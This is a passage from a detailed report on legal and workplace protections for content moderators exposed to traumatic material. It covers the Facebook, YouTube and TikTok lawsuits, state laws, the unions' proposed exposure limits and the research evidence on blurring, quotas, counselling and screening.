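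| Texas | Only if the worker can trace it to a particular event |
| Florida | No, except for first responders such as police officers |

A moderator in San Francisco who developed PTSD over a year of watching beheadings could receive workers' compensation, while a colleague in Tampa with the same illness could not. Courts also differ on whether workers can sue their employer when workers' compensation does not cover their illness.

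Unlike moderators on the platform's own payroll, outsourced moderators may be able to sue the platform, because it is not their employer and the scheme does not directly protect it. But under a separate California rule, the Privette doctrine, a company that hires a contractor is ordinarily not liable for injuries to the contractor's staff. The reasoning is that the company has delegated responsibility for safety along with the work.

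### Scola v. Facebook: the claims and the money

Selena Scola moderated Facebook posts in California for about a year as an employee of the contractor Pro Unlimited. In September 2018 she sued Facebook in the San Mateo County Superior Court, alleging that the work had given her PTSD. Alabama Public Radio's *In Settlement, Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Content Moderators With PTSD* (2020) reported that, according to the complaint, touching a computer mouse could trigger her symptoms. Other former moderators joined the case. They argued that Facebook had failed to follow safety standards it had helped develop.

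Their main demand was medical monitoring, a court-ordered programme of screening and treatment for people a defendant has exposed to a risk. Their lead lawyer, Williams, explains in *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands* that this was meant to keep the claims out of the workers' compensation system, and admits that such cases rarely succeed. Facebook insisted that the moderators had no legal claim, but it asked for settlement talks after both sides had argued the merits in writing, and the talks took a year.

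The parties announced the $52 million settlement in May 2020, and the court gave final approval in July 2021. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement covered people who had moderated Facebook content in California, Arizona, Texas or Florida between 15 September 2015 and 14 August 2020. Top Class Actions' *Facebook moderators $52M class action settlement* suggests that Facebook's own employees also qualified, but the moderators' lawyers describe the group as contractors' staff. In PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* (2021), the lawyers say the group had more than 14,000 members, up from 11,250 when the settlement was announced.

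The fund first paid legal fees, administration and awards to the named plaintiffs. The rest went to moderators in stages:

1. Everyone received $1,000, sent in October 2021, which they could spend on a medical assessment or anything else.
2. A moderator with a qualifying diagnosis linked to the work could claim another $1,500 for treatment, or up to $6,000 for several conditions at once.
3. Moderators with a diagnosis could also submit evidence of other harm and claim damages of up to $50,000, if enough money remained.

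Few people can have received the $50,000 maximum. The first payment cost about $14 million of the $52 million settlement. The lawyers thought that as many as half the moderators, about 7,000 people, might have a qualifying condition, according to IPS News' *Facebook will pay $52 million in settlement with moderators who developed PTSD* (2020). If all 7,000 had claimed $1,500, that would have cost another $10.5 million and left at most $27.5 million before legal fees. That is enough to pay 550 people $50,000 each, or all 7,000 less than $4,000 each. No public breakdown of the final awards appears to exist.

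The claims process was easier than a lawsuit in one respect, because a medical provider had to confirm only that the illness resulted "in whole or in part" from moderating for Facebook. A moderator with earlier depression could meet that test more easily than Spain's sole-cause rule. But moderators had to claim by March 2022, so the fund did not help those whose symptoms appeared later.

### What Facebook agreed to change

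The workplace terms cover all of Facebook's moderation in the United States, not only that in the four states. Moderators who see graphic material daily get weekly individual sessions with a licensed mental health professional. Monthly group sessions are also available, and anyone in crisis can see a licensed counsellor within 24 hours. Facebook also agreed to set guidelines for moderators who ask to stop seeing a particular kind of content.

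Facebook promised viewing tools that mute sound by default and turn videos black and white. It planned to give them to 80 percent of moderators by the end of 2020 and to the rest in 2021. The evidence that such tools help is mixed.

The contractors must screen applicants for emotional resilience. Under American disability law, however, an employer may not require a medical examination, including a psychological test designed to detect a disorder, before making a job offer. Screening may keep some vulnerable people out of the job, but it is a poor substitute for safer work because it does not reduce the number of videos to be reviewed.

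Facebook made these promises and must impose the relevant terms on its contractors. The contractors must also display information about psychological support at each workstation and tell moderators how to report a contractor that breaks Facebook's standards. A moderator who doesn't get the weekly session therefore depends on Facebook to enforce its contract with the contractor, or on the moderators' lawyers to go back to court.

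The lawyers' announcement gives no end date for the terms and names no independent inspector, and there appears to be no public audit of compliance. A later lawsuit suggests that contractual requirements alone may achieve little. Communications Litigation Today's *Cognizant Sought Low-Paid Laborers to Fill Grueling Content Moderation Jobs* (2024) reports the claims of a former moderator, Anderson, against Cognizant, which stopped moderating for Facebook in early 2020. According to the complaint, Facebook's contract already required Cognizant to screen new employees psychologically and give them "wellness" time, yet nobody told Anderson in his interview about the rapes and murders he would see. If this is true, the settlement's screening term was not entirely new, and the earlier version had failed.

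The settlement's terms also do not apply outside the United States. Even by Sama's account, its moderators in Nairobi were scheduled for counselling half as often as the settlement required for American moderators exposed to disturbing content every day.

### The YouTube settlement

A former YouTube moderator, suing as Jane Doe, brought a similar case in September 2020. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it in July 2021 but allowed her to amend it. YouTube, which denied the claims, then agreed to settle for $4,269,070. *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (Williams and Buchanan, 2022) sets out the terms of the settlement, which covered about 1,300 people who had worked for YouTube's contractors anywhere in the United States since January 2016.

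Each person was due the same amount, about $2,079, after up to $1.4 million was taken out of the settlement for legal fees and expenses. They did not have to file a claim or prove an illness, according to *Class Action Says Court Must Intervene to Protect YouTube Content Moderators* (2022), a case summary by ClassAction.org. This suited people afraid to describe their symptoms, but a moderator with severe PTSD would receive no more than one who had stayed well. The court scheduled its final approval hearing for February 2023.

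| Subject | Facebook | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Individual support | Weekly, for people who see graphic material daily | Every two weeks, for at least 45 minutes |
| Group support | Monthly | Monthly |
| Applicants | Screening for resilience | Transparent job descriptions, and training for new staff |
| Viewing tools | Muted sound, black-and-white video | None |
| Secrecy | Information on reporting contractors | Whistleblower hotline and a limit on non-disclosure agreements |
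| Maximum exposure or quota | None | None |

YouTube's terms deal better with two of the problems that moderators describe elsewhere. They prohibit employment decisions that penalise a moderator for using the support. They also stop YouTube from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against a class member who describes the work to someone with whom they have a confidential relationship, such as a doctor or lawyer, which would not include a journalist. The class member must believe in good faith that the disclosure is necessary or important for their well-being or legal rights.

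### Control through software: the TikTok case

Reece Young and Ashley Velez, who reviewed TikTok videos for contractors in Tennessee and Nevada, sued TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, in 2022. Judge Vince Chhabria's two rulings on their claims show what contractors' staff in California may have to allege to get past the Privette doctrine.

In October 2022, Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in *Young v. ByteDance Inc*, which the moderators had already amended once. A company may supervise the results of a contractor's work without becoming liable for the safety of that work, and he counted quotas, surveillance and the supply of software as part of that supervision. He also found that the moderators had not explained how TikTok prevented their employers from protecting them.

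The next version of the complaint alleged specific faults in TikTok's review software: it did not mute sound or alter disturbing images, and its sorting system put graphic videos in queues that were supposed to exclude them. Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the negligence claim to proceed in *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2023).

Under California law, a hirer can be liable if it retains control over part of the work, uses that control, and so contributes to the injury. TikTok allegedly had full control of the software, so the contractors could not add a blurring tool or fix the queues. Chhabria rejected the argument that the contractors could have offered more counselling. In his view, a company that blocks an obvious safety measure should not escape liability just because someone else could treat the harm afterwards.

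He found the question of quotas harder, because contractors might have a duty to object to unsafe targets. But TikTok allegedly imposed the quotas through its software, and they kept moderators from using the available counselling. He also saw no reason to limit such claims to physical injuries, and accepted that faulty software could count as unsafe equipment.

The ruling supports the argument Kenyan moderators make about Meta's review system, although it does not bind a court in Nairobi. Its authority is limited even in the United States, since Chhabria had to assume that the allegations were true and applied California law to work in other states only because both sides agreed to it.

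The case never reached trial. Velez had agreed with her employer, Telus, to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria later dismissed her claims, holding that she could not avoid arbitration by suing only TikTok. In February 2025 he refused to let Young represent other moderators. Mealey's *Class Certification Denied In Moderator Suit Against TikTok For Lack Of Standing* (2025) explains that Young, as a former moderator, lacked standing for some of the relief he wanted. He had offered no evidence that moderators leave too quickly for a current one to pursue a class action.

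Young settled on undisclosed terms in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025). As far as is publicly known, the case brought other moderators no money, counselling or changes to the software.

### Suits that failed in Florida

Moderators who sued both Facebook and Cognizant in Florida did worse. In May 2021 a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed all their claims in *Garrett-Alfred v. Facebook, Inc.* They had argued, among other things, that the companies fraudulently concealed the dangers of the work. Some of them sued Cognizant again and lost again. Goldman reports in *Content Moderators’ Lawsuit Over Traumatic Work Fails Again* that the court wanted to know who at Cognizant should have warned them, and precisely when and where.

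Moderators chose to allege fraud, and workers' compensation gave them a reason to avoid an ordinary negligence claim against their employer. But American courts require claimants to describe fraud in detail, which is difficult when the complaint is that nobody gave a warning. After the first ruling, Goldman wrote in *Court Rejects Content Moderators’ Lawsuit Over Traumatic Work* (2021) that it had never been clear to him which legal remedies might apply. The later TikTok ruling partly answered this question, at least for moderators who can show that a platform controlled the tools.

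### State platform laws

Several states have required large platforms to report on moderation, mainly to inform users and regulators about what the platforms remove. A 2021 Texas law requires platforms to report how often they learned of violations from users, from staff or contractors, and from software. California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required similar details, including whether employees, contractors or software had acted on a post. Neither law requires a platform to report how many moderators it uses or what support those moderators receive.

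X challenged the California law as compelled speech. In September 2024 a federal appeals court found that the parts requiring platforms to report on categories such as hate speech and disinformation probably violated the First Amendment. California agreed in February 2025 not to enforce those parts, including the requirement to report figures on who had acted on posts. Platforms still have to explain when their automated systems involve human review. X sued over a similar New York law in June 2025.

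The US Supreme Court considered the Texas law and a Florida law together in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It returned both cases to the lower courts because they had not examined the laws' full range of applications, and it did not decide whether Texas may require the staffing information. A law that asked only for the number of moderators and their hours of counselling might withstand a challenge better than AB 587 did, because a platform could answer without taking a position on what counts as hate speech.

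No state bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to address moderators' health directly. California's governor signed a bill regulating AI in the workplace around the start of October 2026, according to a news digest on OnLabor. Such rules may affect the software that scores moderators, but they are unlikely to limit what moderators have to watch. Federal bills on AI at work have not become law.

### Settlements compared with regulation

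The settlements have given moderators protections that OSHA has not. They made two platforms responsible for the support that their contractors' moderators receive, and Facebook's settlement also changed how videos appear on moderators' screens. The lawsuit against Facebook took less than three years from filing to final approval of the settlement. By comparison, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a safety standard.

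But each settlement protects only the people who work on one company's service, and a moderator who moves from Facebook to a smaller platform may lose the weekly sessions. Neither settlement changed quotas. A platform facing a similar claim today can cite Velez's arbitration agreement and Young's failure to represent a class, so it has less reason to offer changes for everyone. It can settle with a single moderator through a confidential payment alone.

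*Community Guidelines* (Drootin, 2021) favours combining voluntary corporate commitments with standards shaped by workers, partly because this could protect companies from lawsuits and government regulation. The combination could produce better rules than a court or OSHA would write. However, the plaintiffs in both settled cases alleged that the platforms ignored safety standards they had helped create, so voluntary commitments would need outside enforcement.

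A binding safety standard would cover more people. Silbermann suggests using the industry's own guidance as a starting point, limiting daily exposure to graphic material and letting moderators opt out of certain images. California could adopt such a standard without waiting for the federal government, as it did for heat in 2005. Since 2022, it has also barred warehouse employers from setting quotas that prevent workers from taking meal or toilet breaks. Extending that rule to content moderation would address a problem that neither settlement covered.

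Safety standards for employees would still not cover people whom companies classify as self-employed. OnLabor's digest reported at the end of September 2026 that workers who train AI systems had begun suing over their classification. If they win employee status, their employers will owe them the general duty, but it will still focus on physical harm. They will also normally gain workers' compensation and lose the right to sue those employers for negligence, which is a bad trade for someone with PTSD in Florida.

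## The unions' proposed standards and the evidence for limits and support

Neither American settlement limited how much graphic material a moderator may see, nor does any law in Europe, Kenya, India or the Philippines. In June 2025 the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators proposed a limit of one hour a day, as part of eight standards it calls protocols. Some of these standards have more evidence than others. Google has tested greyscale images on its own moderators, for example, but the one-hour figure does not come from a study.

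### The eight protocols

Unions from nine countries helped to write the mental health protocols and ratified them in Nairobi, according to UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025). The content moderators' alliance is demanding that TikTok, Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and other technology companies apply the protocols throughout their supply chains, but the protocols are not binding.

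1. **Exposure limits.** Moderators see at most one hour of "egregious" content a day and five hours a week, and rotate to milder work. The content appears blurred, in greyscale or as excerpts. Moderators can ask to leave a queue without penalty.
2. **Quotas.** Egregious content has no quota, and other content has a realistic one. People, not software, judge performance, and toilet breaks count as working time.
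3. **Training.** Job adverts state that the work involves harmful material. Moderators get paid trauma training before they start and every year afterwards, and their managers get it within two weeks of joining. Non-disclosure agreements do not cover health or working conditions.
4. **Counselling.** Licensed therapists who are independent of the employer offer individual sessions of at least 45 minutes a month. Peer groups also meet monthly, and support continues for at least 24 months after the contract ends.
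5. **Stable employment.** Moderators have permanent, full-time contracts with a living wage, sick pay and health insurance.
6. **Safety committees.** Workers elect their own representatives to joint committees that help to audit conditions.
7. **Migrant workers.** Employers provide contracts in the worker's own language and pay for legal help with visas. Where possible, the right to stay does not depend on one employer.
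8. **The right to organise.** Employers do not oppose unions, and bargain with those they recognise.

The weekly exposure limit adds nothing to the daily one for someone who works five days a week, but it matters where a six-day week is normal, as in India. The counselling standard is modest, since YouTube's settlement provided for individual sessions twice as often. But the unions also propose two years of support after the job ends, which could help people whose symptoms appear late. Neither settlement's published terms include this.

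### The survey behind the protocols

UNI Global Union based the protocols on its survey of 206 moderators, its interviews and a comparison with other jobs that involve trauma. In the survey, 80.7 percent said their employer needed to do more for their mental health, and over 70 percent moderated sexually explicit or violent content. Complaints about mental health were half as common among those who felt adequately trained.

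That last result is encouraging but does not show that training prevents illness. Employers that train moderators well may also set lower quotas, and moderators who are coping may remember their training more favourably. The report gives no response rate or breakdown by country, so readers cannot check whether a few bad sites account for most of the complaints.

The interviews explain some of the protocols' details. One team leader gave all the sexually explicit content to the worker who seemed best at reviewing it, with no rotation. At another site, moderators had to watch two streams of videos at once. A moderator with access to a therapist said the therapist was there only to decide who was still fit to work.

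### Company responses and adoption

Telus Digital said it already complied with the protocols, and Meta said it audited contractors to check that they provided the required support on site, according to *'Bosses see us as machines'*, a report by Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service. Meta's response covers only some of the protocols.

Telus's claim is hard to accept in full. Berfin Şirin Tunç, who moderated TikTok for Telus in Turkey, told Context that if she stayed away from her computer, her team leader would ask where she was and say the queue was growing. Fifteen workers there are suing Telus, saying it dismissed them for organising a union. Telus says it respects the right to organise and that a Turkish labour ministry report attributed the dismissals to performance. But UNI Global Union points out that Telus's annual report lists unionisation as a business risk. The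 works council member whom Telus suspended in Essen got his job back after his union took legal action.

No law, contract or collective agreement appears to have adopted all eight protocols. The nearest equivalent, which predates them, is a global agreement that Teleperformance signed in December 2022. It covers 440,000 employees in 88 countries and includes commitments on union rights, health and safety, and content moderation, according to UNI Global Union (2022). A local deal followed in Colombia (UNI Global Union, *Teleperformance, UNI Americas and Utraclaro have reached an agreement*, 2023), and moderators there have since won a collective agreement. A year after the global agreement was signed, UNI Global Union reported that the company and the unions had also formed an international working party on health and safety.

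This shows that a large outsourcing company can negotiate over moderators' safety. But the global agreement predates the one-hour limit by two and a half years. The unions' 2025 report presents Teleperformance as a better example than Telus, although it does not say that Teleperformance has accepted the limit.

### The evidence for each measure

| Measure | Main evidence | People studied |
|---|---|---|
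| Greyscale and full blurring | Experiment in live review queues | Working moderators at Google |
| Blurring that the viewer controls | Online experiment | Crowdworkers |
| Daily limits and rotation | Surveys of exposure, and analogy | Working moderators; police |
| No quotas for the worst content | Interviews, and analogy | Moderators; emergency dispatchers |
| Counselling and peer support | Surveys | Working moderators |
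| Resilience training | Follow-up without a comparison group | Working moderators at TaskUs |
| Screening of applicants | No comparison of screened and unscreened staff | Working moderators at TaskUs |

### Blurring and greyscale

The most realistic experiment is by two Google researchers, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*. They altered images in a live review queue and tested moderators before and after the change. Greyscale improved moderators' mood without stopping them from catching the most violent images, according to a summary in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020). Blurring irritated the moderators, although they could reveal the original image by moving the mouse over it.

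Das and colleagues then tested whether people would tolerate blurring better if they could reveal only a small part of an image at a time. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to sort three sexual, three violent and three harmless images. A strong blur that participants could not remove lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points. When participants could uncover a small area by moving the mouse over it, they were as accurate and as fast as people who saw the unblurred images.

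They also expected the job to be less tiring. Asked to imagine doing this work, 18 percent of the people with this design said it would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40 percent of those who saw unblurred images. The figure was 51 percent for a similar design that required a click for each area, so a badly designed tool may be worse than none. Judging by the percentages, only about 30 to 40 people tried each of these designs. Each person saw at most six disturbing images, while a moderator may see hundreds in a day.

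Blurring can also hide details that a moderator needs, and both blurring and greyscale can strain the eyes, according to *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023). This fits the unions' finding that moderators switch blurring off to protect their accuracy scores. Researchers have therefore tried to soften content without obscuring it. *HateBuffer* (2025) does this for written hate speech by changing the text. *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions* compared six techniques for video in a crowdsourced experiment and two controlled studies. Turning videos into cartoons, or showing pleasant videos between them, reduced negative emotions.

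Pleasant images worked less well for experienced moderators. In *Awe versus Aww*, more than 300 of them judged 200 invented text posts and saw baby animals or beautiful landscapes during their breaks. The longer they had been moderating, the worse they felt, which probably cancelled out most of the benefit. The two studies used different content and timing, so they do not directly contradict each other. But the second is a good reason to repeat successful crowdworker experiments with working moderators before writing the results into law.

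### Daily limits, rotation and quotas

The surveys of moderators support reducing how often people see distressing content. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators exposed daily were the most distressed, while those exposed weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those exposed less often. But they did not measure minutes of exposure, so their results cannot show whether one hour a day is safer than two. A moderator who sees graphic content for an hour every day would still be in the most distressed group.

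UNI Global Union writes that its limit mirrors best practice in emergency services, but none of its examples involves a daily cap in minutes. The examples support rotation. Some Canadian services move staff out of homicide or child abuse units after a set time, and emergency dispatchers in the United States and Germany have rotating shifts. UNI's report takes these examples from professional bodies' websites rather than from studies of whether the practices work.

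Moderation differs from police work in ways that could make the limit too strict or too lax. A detective may meet victims and, unlike a moderator, be in physical danger. But EU-OSHA identifies repeatedly watching others suffer without being able to intervene as a particular source of distress in moderation.

The case for removing quotas relies on what moderators report. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Outsourced migrant content moderators report severe detrimental mental health impacts* describes European focus groups in which moderators said performance targets made it impossible to take enough wellness breaks. The unions' analogy with dispatchers again supports less than they demand, because dispatchers are exempt from productivity targets only temporarily, when they return to work after a critical incident.

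Still, there is a good argument for the demand. Breaks, blurring and counselling all take time, and a quota penalises moderators for using them. An employer could test this by suspending quotas for some teams first and comparing their sick leave and error rates with other teams' rates. It should also track viewing time, because moderators without a quota might spend longer on each violent video.

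### Counselling, training and screening

Surveys give mixed results on counselling. At the entertainment company that Spence and DeMarco studied, people who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress was not significantly lower. Sixty percent of moderators said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40 percent thought it improved their mental health. *When Testing AI Tests Us* reports that an earlier survey by Spence and colleagues found no link between using such services and lower distress, but that moderators who talked to their colleagues were less distressed.

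These surveys may understate the benefit of counselling, because people who feel ill are more likely to seek it. They may also overstate the benefit of talking to colleagues, because depression often makes people withdraw. A trial that randomly assigned moderators to different kinds of support would avoid both problems.

The evidence for making counsellors independent is somewhat better. Moderators who worried about confidentiality had more distress, more secondary trauma and lower wellbeing, and these outcomes were linked much more strongly to that worry than to use of the service. Distress can make people more suspicious, so it may partly cause the worry. But independence costs little compared with the counselling itself, and moderators who fear that a therapist will report to management have little reason to be honest.

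UNI Global Union also recommends compulsory debriefing after exposure to severe content, as some emergency services do. This recommendation needs more caution, because a Cochrane review of randomised trials found that a single debriefing session did not prevent PTSD in trauma victims. The trials studied individuals after one event rather than teams with daily exposure, but they show that debriefing is not necessarily effective just because emergency services commonly use it.

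TaskUs, an outsourcing company, conducted the largest follow-up of a training programme, using its own moderators. Attendance at the resilience sessions, which were held in paid time, was 80 to 90 percent. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* covers 311 moderators, 131 of whom also completed a third survey, on average about 14 months into the job. Their average score for secondary traumatic stress rose from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, a change small enough that it could be due to chance. Burnout rose by 1.2 points, which was statistically significant but also small.

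TaskUs suggests that the programme probably helped to keep trauma scores stable, but the study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether scores would have risen without it. The moderators who stayed in the study were also healthier at the start than those who didn't. The published averages imply that the 180 moderators missing from the third survey started with an average trauma score of about 21.8. Some had joined too late to complete that survey, but others may have left because of the work.

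The researchers argue that it would be unethical to withhold support from a control group. But TaskUs could test a new version of the programme without withholding support from anyone, by introducing it at different sites in random order and comparing them with sites still using the old version.

TaskUs also screens every applicant with a test meant to predict success in the job and reduce the risk of trauma. Because it hires nobody without the test, the study cannot show whether screening works. An earlier TaskUs study found that more resilient moderators had less burnout and secondary trauma, which makes it plausible that screening helps, but that study does not show how many applicants the test would wrongly reject. The unions leave screening out of their protocols and instead ask employers to describe the content honestly so that applicants can decide for themselves.

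### What a legal limit would need

A legal exposure limit needs a measure that companies cannot easily manipulate. If the law counted only minutes, an employer could play videos at triple speed and show three hours of footage in one. If it counted only items, a 20-minute torture video would count the same as a photograph. The law could cap both and require work to stop when a moderator reaches either limit.

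It also needs a list of what counts as "egregious", because the protocols do not define the word and companies would have an interest in defining it narrowly. The list could name killings, torture, suicide, sexual violence and the abuse of children or animals, and a regulator could have the power to add to it. Moderators can become ill from milder material too, so employers would still have to assess the risks of everything not on the list.

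Nobody knows a safe level of exposure, so the threshold would be a judgement, as it is for asbestos. Legislators could start with the unions' figure and require a review after three years, using data that companies would have to collect.

Measuring exposure is easier, because review software already records which items a moderator opened and for how long. But the platform often holds that record, while the outsourcing company has the legal duty to protect the moderator. The law would therefore have to require platforms to share the record with the employer, the moderator and inspectors. Exposure should also be counted for each moderator rather than for each queue, because at TaskUs even teams assigned to less severe content sometimes encountered very harmful material.

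A company could evade the limit by labelling a beheading as "mature content" or by sending the excess to freelancers. An elected safety committee could check a random sample of labels, and the limit could also cover freelancers. Workers might help the company evade the limit if graphic content earned them a bonus, and paying them the same for all content would remove much of that temptation.

### Two shifts of the same length

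Telus told Context that distressing material makes up less than 5 percent of what its moderators review. The example below compares a shift at 5 percent with a shift in a queue for violent videos. Each moderator spends seven hours of the shift reviewing. All the figures except the 5 percent are invented.

| | General queue | Violence queue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of reviewing time that is graphic | 5% | 60% |
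| Graphic minutes per day | 21 | 252 |
| Graphic time in a five-day week | 1 h 45 min | 21 h |
| Over the unions' daily limit by | – | 192 min |

Both shifts comply with working-time law, but under the unions' limit the second moderator would have to leave the violence queue after an hour.

A site average can hide the second shift completely. If a company has 120 moderators and 5 percent of their total reviewing time is graphic, that is 2,520 minutes a day. If ten specialists do all of it, each gets 252 minutes, and the company can still truthfully report 5 percent. Exposure could be higher if the company means 5 percent of items rather than of time. For example, if each graphic item took three times as long as an ordinary one, 5 percent of items would fill almost 14 percent of the time.

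A one-hour limit would require at least 42 people to share the 2,520 minutes. The company would not have to hire anyone, but 32 more moderators would see graphic material, and all 42 would see it every day. All 120 could instead do two sessions of about 53 minutes a week. That avoids daily exposure, but everyone at the site would see graphic material.

Sharing the graphic work is also limited, because one hour is only a seventh of the reviewing time. If more than about 14 percent of the site's work is graphic, the company must hire more people, remove more content automatically or pay moderators for other tasks. Exceeding that share could become common if AI takes over spam and other easy cases.

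### The case against fixed limits

As the example shows, the most serious objection to a limit is that it spreads exposure without reducing it. Sharing the work prevents more illness than it causes if harm rises steeply with each extra hour, but it could cause more than it prevents if one video can injure a vulnerable person. Existing studies cannot show whether sharing the work reduces illness overall. The safest approach is to apply a limit only after the company has removed known copies and softened the remaining images, so that there is less exposure to share.

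Moderators also differ in how much they can tolerate, which makes any single number look arbitrary. Tunç told Context that the first time she saw graphic content at work, she had to leave the room and go home. An hourly limit would not have helped her, while a colleague might manage two hours a day for years. These differences are a reason to treat the limit as a maximum and let people skip items before they reach it, as the unions and EU-OSHA both propose. They are a weaker argument for having no maximum, because moderators who depend on their employer for a visa may not dare to say they have reached their own limit.

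A daily limit on graphic content could reduce some moderators' pay. If specialists earned an extra €3 for each hour of such content, someone who reviewed it for 252 minutes a day would get an extra €12.60, and a one-hour limit would cut this to €3. Some moderators have already lost pay by opting out of the worst content. A law could prevent both problems by requiring a flat supplement for everyone who does this work and full pay for time spent away from it.

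The limit is harder to apply to small language teams. A platform with two Amharic-speaking moderators and 252 minutes of graphic Amharic content a day would need five moderators to stay within it. Until the platform hired three more, some violent posts would stay online longer or be screened by software that may be less accurate in Amharic. An exemption for small teams would leave their members with the longest exposure, so a short transition period for hiring would be better.

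Employers can also object, correctly, that nobody has shown that a one-hour limit works. A government could test the limit by introducing it at different sites in random order over a year. Researchers could then compare sick leave, resignations and confidential health assessments at sites with and without the limit, including assessments of moderators who had left.
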